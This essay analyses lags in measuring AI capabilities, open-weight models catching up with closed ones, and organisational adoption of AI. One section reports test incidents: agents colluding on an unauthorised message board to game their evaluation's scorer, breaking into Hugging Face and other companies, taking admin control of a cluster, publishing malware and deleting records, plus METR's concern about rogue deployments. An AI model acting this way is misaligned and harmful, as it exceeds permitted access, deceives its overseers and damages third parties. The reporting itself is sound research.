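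AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that these horizons doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, a sevenfold rise (2.8 doublings) takes about 13 months, so a tester who kept the smaller budget would have had to wait that long to see a 14-hour horizon. This figure is rough, partly because the 14-hour horizon is extrapolated beyond AISI's longest task, which it lists as 12 hours. The gap between results from the two budgets seems to be growing, since the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

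Results are very different in other subjects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) evaluated six models with far more tokens than published tests usually allow.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
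| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Command-line computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The programming gains are small partly because testers already allow large budgets there. In medicine, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI says the gains differ because extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. The mathematics result is based on only 12 problems.

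McFadyen and colleagues also counted a task as solved if any of the model's answers was right, and in half the runs they told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. A hacker gets such feedback automatically, by seeing whether a break-in works, but a patient with a medical question usually can't tell whether an answer is correct.

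Attackers can also afford larger token budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with the 50-million-token cap cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testing is expensive because testers have to run many tasks several times each, whereas an attacker with one target pays only for attempts on that target. An attacker may therefore get better performance from a model than its official testers did.

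### Why testers notice late

*Detection lag* is the time between a model crossing a danger threshold and somebody noticing. Paolo Bova, a researcher at Teesside University, has modelled it in two ways.

The earlier model appears in Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. It ranks tests by the severity of the danger they can reveal, and takes the most severe danger found as the estimate. A model fails every test beyond its ability, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. Suppose that testing is equally dense at every level of danger, with density r, and that a model has advanced a distance z beyond the threshold. The chance that testers have noticed is then

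1 − e^(−rz).

When a model crosses the threshold, z and the chance of detection are both zero. The chance of detection reaches 50% when z = 0.69/r, so with half as many tests, a model gets twice as far past the threshold before testers have an even chance of detecting the crossing.

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) added the cost of testing. The simulation uses METR's early finding that time horizons doubled every seven months. It also uses METR's cost data, in which a task that takes people twice as long costs about twice as much to run. A thorough evaluation covers tasks that the model completes anywhere from 90% to 10% of the time. When money is short, testers drop the longest tasks first.

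The longest tasks account for most of the cost. With half the necessary budget, testers can only include tasks up to about half the full test's maximum length, which makes their test about as hard as a full one from seven months earlier. With an eighth of the budget, the maximum length falls to about an eighth, and the test is about as hard as a full one from 21 months earlier.

Bova set the danger threshold at a time horizon of about two weeks. In the simulations, testers who tracked a score weighted towards harder tasks noticed the crossing late unless they had nearly the full budget. The smaller the budget, the more likely they were to miss it before the simulation ended in 2030. Testers who fitted METR's curve to the tasks they could afford did not have this delay, but the simulated models followed the same kind of curve, which gave the method an advantage it might not have with real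 models. The method also needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on its longest cybersecurity tasks, even with the smaller budget.

Bova and colleagues argue that competition between developers can keep testing from getting enough resources or keep anyone from acting on the results. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some outside testers reported already having days instead of weeks to study a model before release, often through a shared connection with strict usage limits. Companies grant this access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Barnett and Thiergart add that a dangerous capability could emerge between two scheduled tests, or at the same time as the milder capability that was supposed to warn of it.

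### Models that developers keep to themselves

Companies usually use their strongest models internally before the public can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts this period at weeks or months. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and released it only to selected organisations.

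Some models are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described one that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and generating data. The company said its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models, which made it less confident in its assessment of the risk.

By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to more than two dozen sources cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and some wanted to keep future models for internal use. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

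A lag counted from a release date leaves out the time a capability existed before the public saw it. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and a customer relies on it by September. The lag is two months from release and eight months from completion. The two-month figure is the right one for predicting how quickly customers adopt a new product, while the eight-month figure shows how much time society could have had to prepare if the developer had disclosed the capability in January. The developer could use the model from January, so its lag was close to zero.

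Trends are less sensitive to how long developers use models internally before releasing them. The estimate of nine months between 50% and 80% success compares one release date with another, so a constant delay cancels out. But if developers start to wait longer to release models, progress in public models will appear to slow down even if research has not. If they stop releasing their best models altogether, release dates will provide no information about the most advanced systems.

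### Harm during testing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. No one had told them to attack either company.

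*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the evaluation, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the evaluation was scored so they could trick the scorer. The public model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release.

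The incident also involved a detection lag. An OpenAI team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who responded to a related outage in early July did not know how significant these were. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, about eight weeks after its staff saw the first signs. Bova's models leave out this kind of delay, in which somebody sees the evidence but the people who need to know what it means are not told.

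OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, described unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records.

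The fourth incident took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so the lag from release to harm was negative. Anthropic did not discover the incident until August, about seven months later, because its first search had missed the relevant records. The research prototypes at both companies have no release date, so this lag cannot be measured for them.

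All these incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests in which the models were asked to attack something, with the usual safeguards reduced or switched off. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and the known damage was modest. The incidents show that an AI system can cause harm without being released or adopted. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote on X that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." But the incidents are weak evidence of how often such harm will happen or how bad it could get.

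METR has also examined agents in everyday use inside AI companies. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge.

### Whether developers exaggerate

Developers may have reasons to make their unreleased models sound powerful. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public while trying to reassure governments about dangerous models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether that disclosure was marketing. Investors could read an admission of break-ins as proof of a strong product, though it seems a risky way to advertise. The employees who spoke to Mills might instead overstate a model's power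 because they are frightened of it.

Anthropic's own earlier account, from August, was more restrained. It described Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", without a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Both accounts could be accurate, since Anthropic may have trained stronger models in the three months between them.

Some of the evidence does not depend on trusting the developer. Anyone with the right software can check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although one proof does not show how often the model succeeds or what it costs to run. Hugging Face found the intrusion in its own systems before it knew who was responsible. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and found that it could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI cautioned that its practice networks were easier targets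 than real ones.

Outside researchers can also examine models that the public never sees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that an Anthropic risk report had not adequately supported its reassuring conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

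An outside group could check this most usefully by regularly running the best internal and public models on the same tasks with the same token budget. If the internal model's time horizon were four times as long as the public model's, for example, it would be two doublings ahead, or about seven months at the recent pace. Mills's report contains no such measurement, so "far more powerful" could mean a lead of a few months or of more than a year.

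## How soon a capability reaches people its developer does not control

The developer of a closed model loses control over a capability once somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. *Access lag* is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from about two to ten months. They differ mainly in the tests used and the rule for deciding that one model has caught up with another.

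Safeguards on open-weight models are easy to defeat. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic published this work and competes with Z.ai, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found similar weaknesses in an earlier Z.ai model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious questions but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to attack a computer.

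### How to measure the lag

The usual way to measure access lag is to take an open-weight model's score and count back from the model's release to the first day a closed model reached that score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses this method with a general index from Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, came out on 1 December with a lag of 175 days.

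The lag grows between releases. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and it was 93 days behind. The average lag over every day of the year is therefore longer than the average over release days.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model lagged the best closed model by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was six months under a stricter rule, which required the open-weight model to have the higher score.

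In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated the average lag since January 2023 at about three months, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The later figure falls inside that range, and Epoch had also changed how it calculated the average, so the two estimates don't show that the lag grew. The lag also varied widely around these averages. Epoch rated Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, level with the best closed model of the time, though it was 71 days behind on Raschka's index.

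### Why the estimates differ

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives the fullest account of the cybersecurity tests. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

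DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest closed models for such work. AISI has fewer network tests and so gives their results less weight, but those results suggest that open-weight models are further behind on long attacks than on single skills.

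Whether open-weight models lag further behind closed models in cybersecurity than in other subjects seems to depend on the choice of tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a lag for GLM-5.3 well above Epoch's general figure of four months. But CAISI found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, whose cybersecurity skills matched those of a closed model from four months earlier, while its overall ability matched that of one from six months earlier.

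Whether the test questions are public makes a bigger difference. An analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public ones and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The most likely reason is that their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. Another possibility is that testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower the scores.

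CAISI's results favour the first explanation, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. On three public sets of high-school maths competition problems, the model scored within about three points of Claude Mythos Preview. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 42%, compared with 80% for Mythos Preview. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse on this test than Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed its coding between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

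Two further estimates come from narrower tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) found that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag was about five months.

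| Tests | Date of estimate | Access lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index | October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General index | May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) | Epoch AI |
| General tests, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 6 months | CAISI |
| General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | December 2026 | 2 months | Raschka |
| Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months | Analysis of 17 benchmarks |
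| Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months | Analysis of 17 benchmarks |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, models from January to September 2025 | July 2026 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity, models from 2026 | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 4 months | CAISI |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
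| Cybersecurity, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 5 months | AISI |

A reasonable starting estimate of the lag for a cybersecurity skill is four to seven months. The private benchmarks suggest a longer lag, perhaps eight to ten months, for ordinary work that doesn't much resemble a public test.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that open-weight models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. In the era of reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first closed model. In the era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

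Six months is well over half of 8.5 months, and a trend across three eras depends heavily on which model starts each era and on which tests are used. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek R1 matched a closed model's score in January 2025, after only 130 days, but Cloutier and colleagues say the reasoning gap closed only with an updated R1 in May 2025. They also acknowledge that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, though they still preferred Fable for daily work.

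In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, however, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has widened since. In April 2026, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* put the lag at 6 to 18 months and predicted that the best open-weight models would fall further behind in overall ability. AISI's estimate of the cybersecurity lag shortened between 2025 and mid-2026, but in December AISI judged that the lag had since "broadly held". Forecasters have little reason to assume that the lag will steadily shrink or steadily grow.

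### What shortens and lengthens the lag

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and at first withheld the full version, citing the risk of misuse. That August, two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full version in November.

GPT-3 took much longer to copy than GPT-2. OpenAI described it in May 2020 and offered it only through its own interface. Meta shared a model of the same size with approved researchers two years later, and in July 2022 an international collaboration published BLOOM, a similar-sized model that anyone could download. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and few organisations could afford to train a model that large. Secrecy does not account for the difference, because OpenAI had explained the design of both models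 in papers.

More developers can now afford to reproduce a new capability, and they learn from one another. According to Cloutier and colleagues, by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computing power to work through a problem, the approach behind o1-preview. Once a product shows that a method works, competitors also know that it is worth funding.

Another shortcut is *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves much of the work of discovering good answers, but it passes on only the skills the stronger model shows in those answers.

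A closed model's filters may delay the copying of dangerous skills. In a test by NIST, the US standards institute, Kimi K3 had 41 chances to build an exploit that would let an attacker run any program on the target. It never succeeded, whereas the models with the strongest cybersecurity skills succeeded 20 times on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, could explain this. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so any training data collected from Claude would contain few answers to them.

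That explanation is plausible but unproven, and filters could not block every way of gaining the capability. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise finding flaws in controlled environments. A computer can check whether an attack has worked, so a model can practise this way without answers from a closed model.

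Theft could cut the lag to almost nothing. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. A thief who kept stolen weights private would gain the capability, but published estimates of the lag would not reflect it. Stolen or resold accounts also give outsiders early access, although the developer can close an account once it notices the abuse.

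Developers of open-weight models can lengthen the lag by holding back the weights, but so far the delays have been short. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights ten days after unveiling the model. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety testing and then, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, released them under a licence with few restrictions. The lag would be longer if these companies stopped publishing the weights of their best models. Epoch already lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an interface, although Alibaba has published the weights of many other models.

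### From published weights to an ordinary computer

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but few people own a machine that can run the largest ones. In August 2025 Epoch AI measured how long it took for the performance of the best models to reach a single gaming graphics card that cost under $2,500. The average lag was between 6 and 12 months, depending on the test:

- 6.3 months on a general index
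- 7.3 and 7.4 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning
- 12.4 months on a ranking based on users' preferences

These figures measure the lag behind the best model of any kind, so they already include the access lag. Epoch cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, which would make the real lag somewhat longer.

The card's memory limits the size of the model it can run. Epoch assumed that users would compress a model to about 0.54 bytes per parameter, which lets a card with 32 gigabytes hold a model of about 40 billion parameters and a short working text. Long chains of reasoning take up more memory, and by Epoch's figures, a text of 20,000 tokens would lower the limit to about 25 billion parameters.

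The leading open-weight models are far larger. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and would need six such cards for its weights alone. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 48 cards. Interconnects guessed that a model the size of Mythos might need about 100 data-centre processors, at roughly $10,000 a day.

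Most users can avoid these costs by renting. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3. Once the weights are public, other companies can also host the model and sell access to it. A hosting company can refuse a suspicious customer, but a criminal group with enough money can rent processors and run the model itself.

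By the time an open-weight model matches a closed one, it is usually also cheaper. AISI compared costs at the developers' advertised prices, on tasks that both models in each pair always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, a user could make about 45 with V4-Pro, a large advantage for an attacker who can keep trying. The saving is worth less on long attacks. Using 100 million tokens on the simulated company network cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5, but V4-Pro did not get as far.

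### Sudden jumps and hidden models

The average access lag is a poor guide to how soon a sudden advance will be copied. Suppose open-weight models are always four months behind closed ones, and then a closed model makes a leap that takes nine months to copy. The measured lag stays at four months for the first four months after the leap, because open-weight models are still matching earlier closed models. It then grows by a month every month until it reaches nine. Anyone who relied on the average just after the leap would expect the copy five months too early.

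AISI gave a similar warning in July 2026, saying that its estimate of four to seven months could not be used to predict when open-weight models would repeat the recent leaps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. At least part of the Mythos Preview leap was repeated quickly. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits without human help, and Z.ai published its weights between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This does not show that the two models are equally good at building exploits. Kimi K3, released only weeks before GLM-5.3, was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index but failed all 41 of NIST's tests. A direct test of a dangerous capability is therefore much more informative than a general index.

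Measuring the lag from a model's release also leaves out the time its developer has the finished model before then. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5's score 175 days after Fable 5's release. On their assumption, the capability was about nine and a half months old when Ergo matched it, but the lag measured from release is less than six months.

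## How quickly organisations take up AI

Anyone can download a published model within hours, but a hospital or a bank may take years to rely on one. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that this kind of adoption will be slow. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. So far, the evidence supports their claim that organisations change slowly better than their claim that people are slow to start using AI. They also acknowledge that slow adoption gives little protection against attackers.

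### The argument for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's case has four premises:

1. Invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product, and comes before wider diffusion.
2. Where mistakes are costly, the need for safety slows everything down.
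3. Organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much, and much of what a model would need to know about a workplace is not written down.
4. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to have their full effect.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that large economic effects will take decades even if models keep improving quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they told readers who had adopted their view after the disappointing launch of GPT-5 that they might have misunderstood it, because neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against the thesis.

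Each stage also needs a different measurement. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan assigns benchmarks to invention and studies of uplift (how much more people achieve with an AI system than without it) to products. Surveys measure early adoption, and economic statistics measure the changes that come last. Predicting job losses from a benchmark score therefore skips three stages.

### Safety in high-stakes uses

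Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do and helps decide how to treat them, for example by estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old, and none used transformers, the network design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor give safety as a major reason for using older techniques, because complicated models are harder to test for every situation that may arise. Another possible reason is that simple models predict behaviour nearly as well, so organisations lose little by keeping them.

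Driverless cars are stronger evidence. They improve with practice, but developers had to wait until each stage was safe enough before expanding onto busier roads, and the whole process took more than two decades. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that also improved with practice, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor's medical example, the Epic Sepsis Model, supports the opposite conclusion. They blame its poor results in outside tests on one of its inputs, which recorded whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The model was partly "predicting" a diagnosis that a doctor had already made, and there is no such prescription yet when a hospital needs an early warning.

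The failure shows why hospitals should be cautious, but many American hospitals were already using the model when outsiders tested it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, covers only some health AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Safety concerns slow adoption when somebody can withhold a licence or a payment, but without such a check a hospital can adopt a bad tool quickly.

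### Radiology since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would interpret medical scans better than they do within five years, or ten at most, and both deadlines have now passed.

Developers have produced many AI-enabled medical devices. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* dates the first American authorisations to 1995. The FDA authorised ten in the first decade and 253 in 2024. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) reports that by December 2025 the FDA's list included 1,039 tools for medical imaging, nearly 80% of the total. The software company IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 devices of all kinds in the September 2026 list.

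Demand for radiologists nevertheless grew faster than supply. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that their number in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and in May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. The economist Joshua Gans quotes figures showing that training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of radiologists to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

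Several things kept radiologists busy. Their caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because the population was ageing and partly because AI had made scans cheaper and faster to produce. Radiologists also advise other doctors, and some perform procedures, so they spend the time they save on reading scans on other work. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, however accurate AI becomes.

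AI tools for radiology do not always save time. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford University's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News in July 2026 that detection software can slow radiologists down, because they have to check every finding it flags. But Rad AI says its software, which drafts the conclusions of radiology reports, saves radiologists almost an hour a shift.

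Radiology is good evidence that a tool can perform well for years without replacing the people who do the work. According to Narayanan's slides, nobody seems to have identified an ability at which radiologists still beat AI, so Hinton may have been roughly right about the technology but wrong about the jobs. He has since said that he meant only image analysis. However, neither employment figures nor the number of authorised devices can show how much hospitals use AI, because use and employment can rise together and an authorised device may have hardly any customers.

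### Trying a tool and depending on it

Individuals have taken up AI very quickly. Tech.eu reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, up from 100 million in 2023. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across all its products.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor criticised a popular chart showing that ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in two months. They objected that it compared ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until other people join, and with Spotify, which at first required an invitation. They also said that growth slowed once curious people had tried ChatGPT, which reached only 200 million users a year later, but the slowdown did not last.

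The number of users doesn't show how much people use a product, or for what. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. The same research puts the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875%, which implies that AI made the assisted hours about 25% more productive. In a survey, most American doctors said they used AI, but this included software that types up dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

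Another of their examples supports their case less well. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. Then GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, and use rose sharply. Most of that delay came from the product's design, and the developer could remove it in one update.

Official figures for AI use by businesses are much lower than those for individuals. The US Census Bureau surveys a national sample of firms every two weeks. The table combines results from Fortune's *How many companies are using AI* (2024), a Federal Reserve note (2026), the Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* and the US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

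| Period | What the question covered | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| February 2024 | Producing goods or services | 5.4% |
| Mid-2025 | Producing goods or services | About 9% |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | Any business function | 18% |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Any business function | 17 to 20% |

The apparent doubling in late 2025 is at least partly due to the new wording, which also covers firms that use AI only in areas such as marketing or accounts. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that, before the change, the rate had risen by 68% in a year. The rate has risen only slowly under the new wording.

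Counting firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a national bank. Weighting by employment raises the 18% to 32%. Allen also reports that 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them probably use chatbots on their own initiative, without their employers counting it as the firm's use.

Businesses are taking up AI quickly by historical standards. Every technology that Gross and colleagues studied took at least 20 years to reach 20% of its peak use. If nearly all firms eventually use AI, American businesses had almost reached that threshold by May 2026, about seven years after OpenAI announced GPT-2. However, this comparison makes AI adoption look faster than it was, because a firm counts as a user even if one employee occasionally uses a chatbot to edit an email.

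None of these surveys shows how many users depend on AI. Researchers could learn more by asking users what would stop working if the tool disappeared for a week. The programmers who refused to give up AI for METR's second trial had probably come to depend on it, but most of the 1.2 billion people who use OpenAI's products in a given week may not have.

### Whether organisations have to change first

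Software engineering is a good test case because it faces few regulatory barriers and programmers have adopted AI exceptionally fast. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It found that AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the difference by dividing the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering software that the team can take responsibility for. AI has sped up the building, but people still do most of the deciding and delivering.

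There is little sign of mass layoffs due to AI. New York State asks companies to say whether AI contributed to the large job cuts they report. Employers linked AI to cuts affecting only 46 of about 25,000 workers, though they may have reasons not to disclose its role. Federal Reserve economists estimate that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI.

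These effects are larger than the essay's title suggests. A 30% increase in finished products would be a large gain in many industries. A shortfall of 3 percentage points a year for five years would leave the workforce about 14% smaller than it would otherwise have been. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep doing the deciding and delivering whatever models can do, partly because law and professional norms can require a person to be accountable. Societies choose whether to require this, and some may decide not to.

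New organisations may not need to reorganise. The Keating Wheel Company, for example, could design its factory around electric motors. Similarly, some new radiology practices call themselves "AI-native" and claim to make radiologists more efficient, according to WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026). Investors are also buying dental and accounting practices to rebuild them around AI, though Narayanan and Kapoor say this may turn out to be hype. If such firms do well, they could take customers from established competitors long before those competitors finish reorganising.

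### Critics and replies

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast for the labour market in 2035 is probably closer to right than wrong, but argues that adoption is slow because of institutions and that its pace is weak evidence about the technology. It also argues that social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off within years, are better comparisons than electricity or the personal computer. And the 2024 survey of adults left out companies that build AI into their own software, and probably missed the heaviest individual users.

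The point about the survey is fair, though the Census figures partly fill the gap. The choice of comparison matters more. Smartphones and social media spread quickly among consumers, who had little to reorganise, so they are a good guide to the growth of ChatGPT but a poor one to how soon an insurer will let software settle claims.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, published an earlier response called *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He thinks much depends on whether AI systems will start to improve themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that self-improvement would not remove the obstacles outside the laboratory, since a better technical design cannot change a law or an organisation's habits. They admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself.

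A third critic, in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, objects mainly to the name, arguing that "normal" seems the wrong word if the authors expect AI to be able to do much of people's work within a few decades. The authors say they never meant "mundane" and chose "normal" as a contrast to predictions of superintelligence.

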